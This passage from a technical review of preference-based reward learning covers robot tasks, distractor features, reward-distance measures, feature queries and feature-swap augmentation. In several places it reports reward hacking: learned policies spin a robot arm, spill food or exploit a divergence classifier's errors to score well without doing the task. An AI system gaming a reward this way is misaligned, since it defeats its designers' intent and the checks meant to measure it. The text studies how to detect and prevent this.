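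This kind of dependence is not always harmful. On a grid with two goals, the first model's outputs changed greatly, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Saliency can show that a reward depends on a feature, but not how much harm this will do once a policy optimises that reward.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Tien and colleagues used it to estimate how far optimisation had moved the policy from the reward model's training data. They trained a classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those in the training data, used its outputs to estimate the divergence in each direction, and added the two estimates. In Itch Scratching, the divergence was 18.7 with distractors among the inputs and 8.6 without them. In Feeding, it was higher without them, at 7.0 compared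 with 4.7. A large divergence is only a warning, because a good policy may also reach states missing from the training data.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), two rewards can look different but always favour the same policies. One may be a multiple of the other, or it may contain an extra term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, Φ is any function of the state, and γ is the discount on future reward. Over a long trajectory these terms cancel, apart from a contribution from the starting state that no action can change. EPIC first removes them, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution.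 The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance D is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising one reward instead of the other loses at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward used to measure the loss. K must be large enough that K times each transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under each of the two optimal policies. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K is large enough, and the bound guarantees nothing.

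Tien and colleagues' measurements show how much the choice of coverage matters. They compared a larger and a smaller reward network, first on the data used to learn the reward and then on the states reached during policy training. The correlations below are calculated from the distances they measured.

| Reward network | Distance on reward-learning data | Correlation | Distance on states reached in policy training | Correlation |
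|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.210 | 0.91 | 0.707 | 0.00 |
| Smaller | 0.233 | 0.89 | 0.598 | 0.28 |

The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the original data, but lost all correlation with it on the states the policy reached. Labelling errors caused a similar reversal in Feeding. When a simulated person sometimes chose the worse trajectory, the learned reward was closer to the true one on the original data (0.136 compared with 0.165 for perfect labels) but further from it on the states reached in policy training (0.164 compared with 0.130). These differences are much smaller, but the policies trained from noisy labels still performed worse.

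EPIC also needs the true reward, or a good substitute, so it is mainly a tool for benchmarks. Its guarantee has a weakness even with full coverage. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, where a sound distance is one that bounds the possible loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

Some checks on a reward model don't need a fully trained policy, but they must use the behaviour that optimisation will choose from. In the drawer task with 500 simulated labels, Bakshi and Bose's reward model was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with true return across the planner's candidate plans. Luo and colleagues run the initial policy, label the outcome of each attempt from the simulator's record, and compare the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. This check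 gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, and they made the prediction before training in seven.

### Can a penalty or fresh comparisons help?

Tien and colleagues tried to limit the damage by penalising the agent for leaving the training data, but this did not improve performance. They subtracted the estimated KL divergence from the learned reward, with penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. The classifier that estimated the divergence stayed fixed during policy training, and the agent apparently learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well as those of the reward.

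Laidlaw and colleagues had better results with a different penalty. Language-model training commonly penalizes the KL divergence between the actions of the new policy and those of the base policy. They instead compared the states and actions that each policy actually reaches, using the chi-squared divergence. This is the sum of p²/q over all state-action pairs, minus 1, where p is the pair's frequency under the new policy and q its frequency under the base policy. Suppose a pair has a frequency of 10% under the new policy and 0.1% under the base policy. It adds 10 to this sum, but its term in a KL divergence, p ln(p/q), is only 0.46. The chi-squared penalty is therefore large for a policy that concentrates on situations the base policy rarely reaches, where a proxy is least trustworthy.

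Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus such a penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training from human feedback, penalties on the states reached prevented reward hacking and allowed some improvement over the base policy. These results probably differ from those of Tien and colleagues partly because the base policies behaved sensibly, while Tien and colleagues' data mixed expert behaviour with random actions. Staying close to that data did not guarantee that the policy would do the task.

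A penalty helps less when the reward is poor near the base policy. Bakshi and Bose prove that the learned reward can overstate a planner's gain by at most σ√χ², where σ is the spread of the reward's errors across the candidate plans and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Picking the single best of 256 plans makes √χ² about 16. They estimated σ from 100 pairs of candidate plans, ranked by true return, and adjusted the strength of the search accordingly. This was their safest method, but with the 300 human labels it switched the search off. In the drawer study of Luo and colleagues, gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. The initial policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, so a policy could stay close to it and still open the wrong drawer more often.

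Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on trajectories from the current policy. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and trained both the reward and the policy a little further. The policy still performed poorly, even though error on test comparisons stayed very low.

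Bakshi and Bose found the opposite when they used half of their 500 simulated labels on the planner's own episodes in the drawer task. Under hard search, average return rose from 504 to 834. When they also penalised plans on which five separately trained reward models disagreed, the return reached 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

How a learner uses the new comparisons may explain some of the difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes correcting an existing reward in a grid world, using people's preferences between a reference policy and the latest optimised one. Under the standard preference loss, the reward for the reference policy's steps grew without limit, and the new policy stopped exploring other parts of the grid. A modified loss, which favours lowering rewards that contradict a stated preference over raising others, did much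 better. Nobody has tried these variations on Tien and colleagues' tasks, so why their attempt failed remains unknown.

A learner can also choose more carefully which trajectories to ask about from a fixed set. For *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six grid tasks with planted spurious correlations. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. An agent that walks to the goal and stops ends with calm water, so calm water predicts success, even though stopping anywhere would calm it. In the other three, the goal's position or colour follows a pattern in 90% of training episodes, but not in the tests.

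IMPEC picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative about the reward. Comparison questions place this trajectory in an ordered list, and IMPEC then infers how it compares with everything else on the list. If A is preferred to B and B to C, nobody needs to compare A with C. In a water task that also contained lava, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of questions.

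IMPEC improved results mostly by avoiding complete failures. In a follow-up with 25 runs of each method, the learned reward failed in 2 runs with IMPEC and 6 with standard preference learning, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Across the six tasks, only one result was clearly better than the baseline (p = 0.01), and two showed little sign of improvement. Standard learning matched IMPEC's consistency with ten times as many comparisons. More data can help because some trajectories break the correlation, for example when an agent stops away from the goal. IMPEC involves no questions about features, and Chen and colleagues warn that mistaken answers could disrupt its ranking.

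### Deleting the distractors

A person who knows which features are irrelevant can tell the learner to ignore them. Tien and colleagues tested the ideal case by removing every distractor from the reward model's inputs. They could identify the distractors without error because they had the formula for the true reward. Distractors made up 8 of the 13 numbers describing each step in Reacher, 21 of 40 in Feeding and 23 of 42 in Itch Scratching. A real annotator's list would rarely be this complete, so the results are an upper limit for any method that only removes irrelevant features.

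In Reacher, deleting irrelevant features helped greatly. Joint speed was no longer an input, so the learned reward could not encourage the arm to spin. In Feeding, deletion did not help. The spoon's offset from the mouth is a causal feature, so it remained an input, but the reward model still used it incorrectly because it lacked the information that the spoon can go too far. Deleting the offset as well would have removed the distance the model needed.

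Another Feeding experiment removed causal features instead. The task's standard observations don't include how much food is in the person's mouth, on the floor or spilled on the person. Without these counts, the learned reward led the robot to bring the spoon close to the mouth and spill the food. Training on the true reward produced proper feeding from the same observations, so only the reward model needed the counts. Without them, it put more weight on other features, including a joint angle that doesn't affect the true reward.

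The learned reward without these counts had an EPIC distance of 0.684 from the true reward even on its own training data, compared with 0.165 for the reward with them. This fault was therefore detectable before policy training, unlike those of the larger network and the noisy labels. Deleting the joint angle would remove a symptom but would not supply the missing information about where the food went.

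Itch Scratching failed for another reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements, including those from the previous moment. Even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors, it did not learn to recognise scratching. Success improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a yes-or-no input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. In the failed reward, the gradient with respect to each feature stayed nearly constant throughout a trajectory, although contact, movement and force matter only in combination.

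The experiments separate four faults that all lead to an accurate reward and a bad policy.

| Fault | Example | Effect of deleting distractors | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Joint speed earns a bonus in Reacher | Removes the fault | To know that speed is irrelevant |
| Wrong functional form | Moving past the mouth earns more in Feeding | None | To know that closeness counts from either side |
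| Missing feature | Spilled food is invisible to the reward | Cannot restore the feature | A measurement of the food |
| Uncomposed feature | Contact, movement and force don't add up to a scratch | Not enough | A definition that combines them |

One task can have several of these faults. Tien and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, where a reward with 94.3% test accuracy led to a true return of −747, compared with 179 for the benchmark. Only one of the nine inputs is a distractor, and the true reward depends on the craft's distance from the landing pad and how far it tilts in either direction. A wrong functional form is therefore a plausible cause, although Tien and colleagues did not test this.

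Using a small set of well-chosen features can help far more than deleting irrelevant ones. In an early version of their study, Tien and colleagues replaced the raw observations with a few hand-made features that corresponded directly to the true reward, and fitted a weighted sum of them to 2,000 comparisons. The resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of Feeding trials and 90.7% of Itch Scratching trials. Reacher policies did less well, probably because the hand-made features left out the size of the action, which the true reward penalises. Adding the raw observations back made the results worse, even though it gave the model more information.

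Irrelevant features can't simply be deleted from camera images, because they aren't separate inputs. In simulated tasks, Luo and colleagues instead took each completed attempt, put every object that the instruction did not name back in its starting position, rendered the images again and had the same Robometer score them. For example, if the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new images showed that drawer closed. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts.

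Training on these edited images raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same results as training on actual completion. In a red-cube stacking task, training on the original images had raised the share of attempts that stacked a similar-looking decoy from 20% to 69%. With the edited images, that share fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on the edited images opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the originals.

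The method works because the movement of the other objects is a distractor in both tasks, and the instruction is enough to identify it. A cruder rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Outside these tasks, putting objects back in the images can hide movements that matter. Someone who asks a robot to open a drawer usually also cares whether it knocks over a glass, but the edited images would show the glass still standing.

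## How can a learner ask which feature drove a preference?

Removing irrelevant features from a reward model requires someone who can identify them. A person who has just chosen between two options usually has some idea why, so the learner can use a feature query to ask which feature was most responsible for the choice.

Questions about features came to robotics from text classification, where asking whether a word is a strong sign of a category saves people from labelling whole documents. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, first studied what people ask when they are learning. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tasks and could then ask anything they liked. Of their questions, 82% were about a feature of the task, such as whether it matters how you grasp a block. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal,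 add salt to a salad and pour a drink, and the robot asked them scripted questions. Thirteen of the 18 rated its questions about features the smartest. People took 7 seconds on average to answer one, compared with 24 seconds to give another demonstration and 3 seconds to judge whether a movement was correct. The robot did not learn from the answers, so the experiment measured only how people respond to such questions.

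Basu and colleagues developed a way to learn a reward from the answers. Their question is narrower than most that Cakmak and Thomaz recorded because it is about one choice instead of the task in general.

### From an answer to a belief about the weights

Basu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that people can understand. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. Each query shows two trajectories, and the person says which is better and which feature was most responsible for that choice.

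The first answer follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in reward multiplied by a rationality coefficient β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the higher β is, the less often the person picks the worse trajectory. The second answer has a similar formula. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i and dᵢ is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, the probability that the person names feature f is

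P(f) = exp(β w_f |d_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |dᵢ|).

This second formula has its own β, since people may be better at choosing than at explaining. To update its belief, the learner multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability of both answers under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

This example again uses the large red box and the small blue one, with β = 1 and three equally likely sets of weights for size and colour.

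| Stage | (2, 0): only size counts | (0, 2): only colour counts | (1, 1): both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The person picks the large red box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The person answers "size" | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| A second answer of "size" | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

As before, the choice alone changes nothing. The answer "size" has probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, which add up to 1.50, and dividing each by 1.50 gives the third row. One answer cuts the probability of the colour reward to 0.08 but leaves that of the mixed reward unchanged, since someone who values both features equally would say "size" half the time. Only repeated "size" answers make the mixed reward less likely. The calculation treats the second answer as independent of the first, which is doubtful if the learner asks the same person about the same pair, so asking about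 a new pair is better.

A longer list also makes the person less likely to name the right feature. Suppose the list has seven features and only one affects the choice, with a weighted difference of 2. Each of the other six contributes exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, so at β = 1 the person names the right feature 55% of the time. At β = 2.5, the value Basu and colleagues used in most of their simulations, this rises to 96%.

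The formula handles negative weights badly because it takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight. Suppose a passenger gives speed a weight of 1 and closeness to the edge of the road a weight of −2, and two drives differ by 1 on both features. The edge matters twice as much as speed to this passenger, but the formula gives "speed" a probability of 0.95 and "edge" only 0.05. If the passenger answers "edge", the learner takes it as evidence that driving near the edge is good, and only the passenger's choice between the drives provides evidence against that.

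Taking the absolute value of the whole product would fix this, giving "edge" a probability of 0.73. Basu and colleagues do this in their formula for estimating people's rationality, but not in their formula for learning. Another fix is to define every feature so that more of it is better, but one of their driving features rises near the edge of the road, and most passengers would presumably give it a negative weight.

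The model also assumes the two answers are independent once the weights are fixed, so a person can pick the worse trajectory by mistake and still name the right feature. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which people can only name a feature that favours the option they chose. Peng and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for a preference on each feature, as the next section explains.

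### Which pair should the learner show?

Some pairs are more useful than others, so the learner searches for a good one before each question. Basu and colleagues pick the query with the largest expected volume removed, which is the total probability an answer is expected to remove from the current hypotheses before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This equals 1 − Σ P(a)², where P(a) is the probability of answer a averaged over the learner's current belief. It is highest when the learner considers every answer equally likely.

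Choosing the question with the highest expected volume removed can lead the learner to ask useless questions, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed. If both options are identical, every answer is equally likely and the expected volume removed is as high as it can be, yet the learner gains nothing from the answer. The paper proved this for plain comparisons, and the same arithmetic applies when the learner also asks about features. The paper recommends information gain instead, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. Two identical options score zero on this measure, because knowing the person's weights would not help the learner predict the answer.

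The two measures rank questions about the boxes very differently.

| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Large red box or small blue box? | 0.21 | 0 |
| The same pair, plus "which feature?" | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Large blue box or small red box? | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Two identical boxes, plus "which feature?" | 0.75 | 0 |

In practice, a search for the question that removes the most volume often stops at a good question before it reaches a useless one. Basu and colleagues also chose from a fixed pool of 7,000 queries, in which every trajectory was the best one for some plausible reward, so pairs of identical drives were probably rare. But nearly identical options are still a problem for people. Bıyık and colleagues tested 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a physical robot, with 15 questions from each method per task. People found the questions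 chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks, and they preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest two further refinements. The learner can subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop asking when no question's gain exceeds its cost. The cost can also be lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. But if the learner asks "which feature?" about two boxes that differ only in size, a person who answers "size" tells it little about the importance of colour.

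A learner that can change the colours of the boxes doesn't need to ask about features. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of change. It samples several sets of weights from its current belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories that would be most informative. It repeats this in different imagined environments, for example with gravel in place of grass on a delivery robot's route, and shows the person the best pair overall. In simulations and a user study, CRED learned rewards more accurately and with fewer questions than earlier methods. But it can separate two features only if the designers have made the relevant part of the environment adjustable.

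### Letting people say "I don't know"

Sometimes several features contribute about equally to a choice, and the person can't say which mattered most. Basu and colleagues let people skip the feature question, and the learner then updates on the comparison alone. Their simulated person skips when the probability of naming each feature is within 0.066 of an even split, a threshold they took from a pilot study. With seven features, every probability would have to be between about 0.08 and 0.21.

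They tested this option with one set of true weights, 40 queries and 100 repetitions. Letting people skip raised the probability the learner gave the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The total probability of weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8.

Basu and colleagues also told the learner about skipping, so that it could avoid questions people would probably not answer. Surprisingly, the learner did worse with this more accurate model of the person. The probability of the true weights fell to 0.003 and that of close weights to 0.23, about as bad as never asking about features. Basu and colleagues suspected that the expected volume removed works poorly with this model. The flaw that Bıyık and colleagues later found makes that suspicion more plausible, but nobody has repeated the skipping experiment with information gain.

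The learner also loses some evidence by ignoring "I don't know" answers. In the box example, only someone who values size and colour equally would give that answer under this model, so it should show that the mixed reward is the correct one.

### Faster learning, in simulation and with ten people

Basu and colleagues tested feature queries on driving style, using seven features that included speed, distance from other cars, position in the lane and alignment with the road. They simulated 20 people, each with their own set of true weights, and let the learner ask up to 40 queries. One version of the learner asked only for comparisons, and the other also asked about features.

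Feature queries improved all four measures, whether the simulated people answered perfectly or with noise. The learner gave more probability to the true weights and to weights close to them, and its best guess was more similar to the true weights. It also had lower regret, which is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward in test environments. With perfect answers, the statistical evidence for improvement was much weaker for the best guess than for the other measures (p = 0.02).

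They also varied how reliably the simulated people named features, while the learner kept assuming the same reliability. Its performance ranged from about the level reached with comparisons alone, when the feature answers were random, to the level reached with perfect answers. Random mistakes therefore removed the benefit of the feature answers but did little further harm in this test. Systematic mistakes, covered in a later section, may do more.

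To set realistic noise levels, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot study with a few people and estimated the rationality of their comparisons. The estimate was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also answered feature queries. When one drive's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, people pick the better drive 69% of the time at a rationality of 1.6 and 94% of the time at 5.65.

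The pilot doesn't establish whether explaining a choice makes people choose more carefully. Participants thought it does, rating the idea 6.0 out of 7, but the two methods also showed them different pairs. The learner with feature queries selected drives that differed in only a few features, which may have been easier to compare.

A learner should not assume that one value of β suits every kind of question. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports simulations and a user study in which overestimating people's rationality could badly damage the learned reward. Fitting β separately to each type of feedback improved learning, even when people made systematic errors that the model did not describe.

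In the main study, 10 students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 queries of each type and could skip the feature questions. Basu and colleagues learned two rewards for each participant, one from each query type, then showed them the best drive under each reward in 10 test environments. Participants chose the drive based on the richer queries 74% of the time. They also rated those drives higher for matching what they wanted and for balancing safety with efficiency.

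The two methods used the same number of queries, but each richer query contains two questions, so that method collected more answers. Basu and colleagues did not compare how long people spent answering. If a feature answer takes several seconds, as it did in Cakmak and Thomaz's study, people could have used some of that time to make more comparisons.

The study also did not deliberately add a distractor or test the rewards where a correlation from training no longer held, so it shows faster learning but does not establish greater robustness.

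### Reason tags and a neural network

Many reward models are neural networks with no separate weight for each feature, so Basu and colleagues' formula doesn't apply directly. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected similar answers for such a network. For each of 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives, a person picked the better drive and ticked one or more reasons, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". One part of the network learned to score drives and another learned to predict the reasons, with a layer shared between them.

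They then trained driving policies on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned human reward. Three annotators judged pairs of drives without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each version's drives, for two weights on the human reward.

| Training of the human reward | Preferred at weight 0.1 | Preferred at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
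| Preferences and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and a penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Training on reasons as well as preferences worked much better than training on preferences alone, but a penalty that needs no extra answers worked at least as well. Adding reasons to the penalty did not raise the annotators' ratings, although at the higher weight it gave the robot more clearance from obstacles. One likely explanation is that the network only has to predict the reasons, so it can learn to recognise "safe clearance" in the shared layer while still basing its score on something else. In Basu and colleagues' method, by contrast, the person's answer directly affects the weight of the feature they named.

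### When the robot names the feature

A feature query relies on the person knowing what mattered, but people who teach by demonstration can neglect an important feature without noticing. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features the person may have neglected in the demonstrations and tells the person about them.

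In this model, a demonstration is more probable the higher its score Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ, where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, wᵢ is its weight in the true reward and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about wᵢ, because someone who cares a lot about laptops but was distracted could behave the same way as someone who doesn't care about them at all.

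1. **Remove irrelevant features.** A language model reads a description of the task and judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. This matters because people don't control irrelevant features, so these also vary a lot between demonstrations.
2. **Find the neglected features.** The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either attended to the feature or ignored it. It then calculates which set of neglected features best explains the whole pattern.
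3. **Name them and ask for help.** The robot says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature.
4. **Learn from both sets of demonstrations.** The original ones count heavily for the features that the person controlled well and little for the neglected ones. The new demonstrations have the opposite weighting.

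To illustrate the second step, suppose the variation in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended to it. Suppose also the variation in each of the other three features is four times as likely if the person attended to that feature as if they ignored it. If all sets of ignored features start out equally probable, "only the laptop" becomes eight times as probable as "nothing", and four times as probable as "the laptop and one particular other feature".

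The inference can go wrong if features are correlated, because the calculation treats their variances as independent. A person who focuses on three features may also do well on the fourth by accident. In the simulations, demonstrators who ignored height above the table still produced trajectories that scored well from the start.

These simulations used a robot arm with seven joints, ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. The true reward depended on the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table and the angle of the cup. When the demonstrations neglected one feature, asking about the detected feature recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. It also helped by varying amounts when they neglected two. The advantage remained after the researchers added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which had no effect on the true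 reward. No planted correlation made these distractors look important, so the test checks whether the robot avoids wasting questions on them.

### Twelve people, three ways of asking

Merker and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide a physical robot arm by hand. They told everyone the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. In each, they gave three demonstrations for a task where the robot's initial data did not account for distance to the person, and three for a task where it did not account for distance to the laptop.

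The researchers combined these demonstrations with the fixed initial data and measured the change in true reward as a fraction of the range between the worst and best trajectories.

| Condition | What the robot did before asking | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Asked for a demonstration without further information | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Showed how it would currently do the task | −0.016 |
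| Explanation | Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only the explanation improved the reward on average, and it did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001). The improvement was small, about 2% of the range. People who watched the robot often misidentified the problem feature, even though they knew all four goals.

The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers supplied the feature instead of relying on the robot to detect it. The study therefore tests whether people can use a correct explanation, but not the whole system, in which a faulty diagnosis would direct people to the wrong feature.

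Most of the improvement depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the explanation condition produced a change of −0.017, similar to the other two conditions. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). But in the unguided and rollout conditions, a real robot couldn't justify that weighting because it wouldn't know what the person was attending to. Naming a feature helped largely because the learner could use that information to interpret the demonstrations that followed.

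People did respond to the explanations. Most said they emphasised the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. When the robot asked about distance to the person, for instance, participants' average distances from the laptop were spread 3.4 times as widely as in the unguided condition. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed.

The phrase "uncertain about distance to the laptop" has two sensible readings. Some participants kept the arm as far from the laptop as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. Participants can't tell from a feature's name alone what to do about it, so Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

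The explanations did not make teaching noticeably easier, as participants rated their workload similarly in all three conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred watching found it easier to correct a specific movement than to act on an abstract description.

### Asking for comparisons instead

*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by Merker and colleagues, uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. The robot first forms a belief about the weights from the demonstrations, then edits it. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, resets its belief about neglected ones and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. The pull is stronger when a language model labels the feature irrelevant in more of its ten attempts. Information gain then favours pairs that differ in the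 neglected features, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about them.

In simulation, editing the belief raised the true reward by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, relative to starting from the unedited belief. These are averages over 20 combinations of task and neglected features, and the largest gain in any combination was 30.8%. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero also helped, but less, so removing false conclusions about features that matter was an important part of the improvement, as was suppressing distractors. All the test trajectories came from the same collection as the training ones, so these results also concern how quickly the robot learns.

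If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards a good estimate of that feature's weight and needs several comparisons to recover it.

When people are told to focus on one feature, the learner assumes that their answers ignore everything else, so it learns nothing about how to trade that feature off against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as more answers came in.

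A study with 12 people compared using the edited belief, the explanations, both, or neither. After ten comparisons per task, each improved the learned reward on its own, and using both improved it most. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis. People found comparisons easier with an explanation, but some disliked concentrating on one feature and wanted to balance all of them.

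Comparisons also required much less physical effort. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while the separate group who had guided the robot by hand after an explanation rated it at 31.7. The two groups rated the rest of the workload about the same, at 20.1 and 22.7.

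## How does calling a feature irrelevant become new training data?

Basu and colleagues treat each answer about features as evidence about the reward's weights. Peng and colleagues use these answers to create new training examples, in which the two options swap values on the features the person did not mention. They call the method pragmatic feature preferences, after pragmatics, the study of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says.

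### One loss for whole options and single features

For each pair, a person says which option is better and which has the better value on each feature, then describes the features that were important. The reward of an option a is a weighted sum,

R(a) = Σ θⱼ Rⱼ(aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the option's value on feature j, Rⱼ is a learned score for that value and θⱼ is the feature's weight. Training minimises a combination of two losses:

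loss = (1 − β) × (loss on whole options) + β × (loss on single features).

Here β sets the balance between the two losses and is unrelated to rationality. Both losses use the Bradley-Terry model, and each answer adds −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. Suppose the model gives the large red box a 0.88 probability of winning and "large" a 0.73 probability of being the preferred size. The losses are 0.13 and 0.31, and with β at 0.5 the total is 0.22. Peng and colleagues tried several values of β, and 0.5 consistently worked best.

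The loss on single features contains the scores Rⱼ but not the weights θⱼ. An answer of "I prefer large" therefore teaches the learner that large is better than small, but not how much size matters relative to colour. The learner has to get that balance from comparisons of whole options. The formal definition of a feature preference also allows only "better" or "worse", so a person who doesn't care about colour conveys that through the description of important features instead.

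### The swap, step by step

The algorithm takes a set of comparisons, each with a list of the features the person mentioned, and returns a larger set.

1. Start the new dataset with all the original comparisons.
2. For each comparison, mark every feature the person did not mention as irrelevant.
3. List every combination of the irrelevant features.
4. For each combination, make fresh copies of the two options and exchange their values on the features in that combination.
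5. Add the new pair to the dataset with the original preference label.

The fresh copies prevent swaps for one combination from carrying over to the next. Peng and colleagues' short pseudocode omits the copies, but an expanded version in the appendix includes them.

For example, suppose a person prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only colour. The mushrooms also differ in weight and smell, which gives three new comparisons.

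| Features swapped | Preferred mushroom | Other mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | Green, heavy, neutral smell | Red, light, pleasant smell |
| Weight | Green, light, neutral smell | Red, heavy, pleasant smell |
| Smell | Green, heavy, pleasant smell | Red, light, neutral smell |
| Weight and smell | Green, light, pleasant smell | Red, heavy, neutral smell |

If the two options differ in k irrelevant features, each feature can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2^k combinations. One of these swaps nothing, so a single comparison yields up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons, or up to 31 with five such features.

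The new comparisons contain no new judgements about which option is better. If the person picked the wrong mushroom, every copy repeats the mistake. A comparison whose options differ in five irrelevant features also enters the dataset 32 times, while one whose options differ in none enters once. Giving each copy a smaller weight would even this out, but the published algorithm does not.

### Why swaps push an irrelevant weight to zero

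In a weighted sum, let s be the relevant features' contribution to the difference in reward between the two options, and u the contribution of an irrelevant feature. The difference is s + u in the original pair and s − u after the swap. The loss over both is

L(u) = ln(1 + e^−(s + u)) + ln(1 + e^−(s − u)).

Replacing u with −u only swaps the two terms, so the loss is symmetric around zero. Each term is convex (its graph curves upwards), so their sum is convex too. A symmetric convex function is lowest at zero, so the best weight for the irrelevant feature is zero whatever the weights on the relevant features are.

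The three rewards for the red and blue boxes show the effect.

| Weights (size, colour) | Loss on the original pair | Loss on the swapped pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): only size counts | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.254 |
| (1, 1): both count equally | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 |
| (0, 2): only colour counts | 0.127 | 2.127 | 2.254 |

Only the swapped pair distinguishes the three rewards. The argument extends to several irrelevant features because, across the full set of combinations, each feature's contribution appears with a plus sign as often as with a minus sign.

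Swaps also block both of the ways a spurious feature gains weight in Moya and colleagues' analysis. Across a comparison and its copies, the preferred option has the higher value of the irrelevant feature exactly half the time, regardless of how the relevant features differ.

The argument assumes the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. A neural network can combine features in other ways, and then the swap may not be enough. Suppose a network gives a large red box a reward of 10, a small blue one 8, a large blue one 0 and a small red one −2. It scores large red 2 above small blue and large blue 2 above small red, so its loss is 0.254, the same as for the reward based on size alone. Yet it also scores small blue 8 above large blue. Ties between boxes that differ only in colour would expose this fault. Moya and colleagues use ties of this kind in their tie training.

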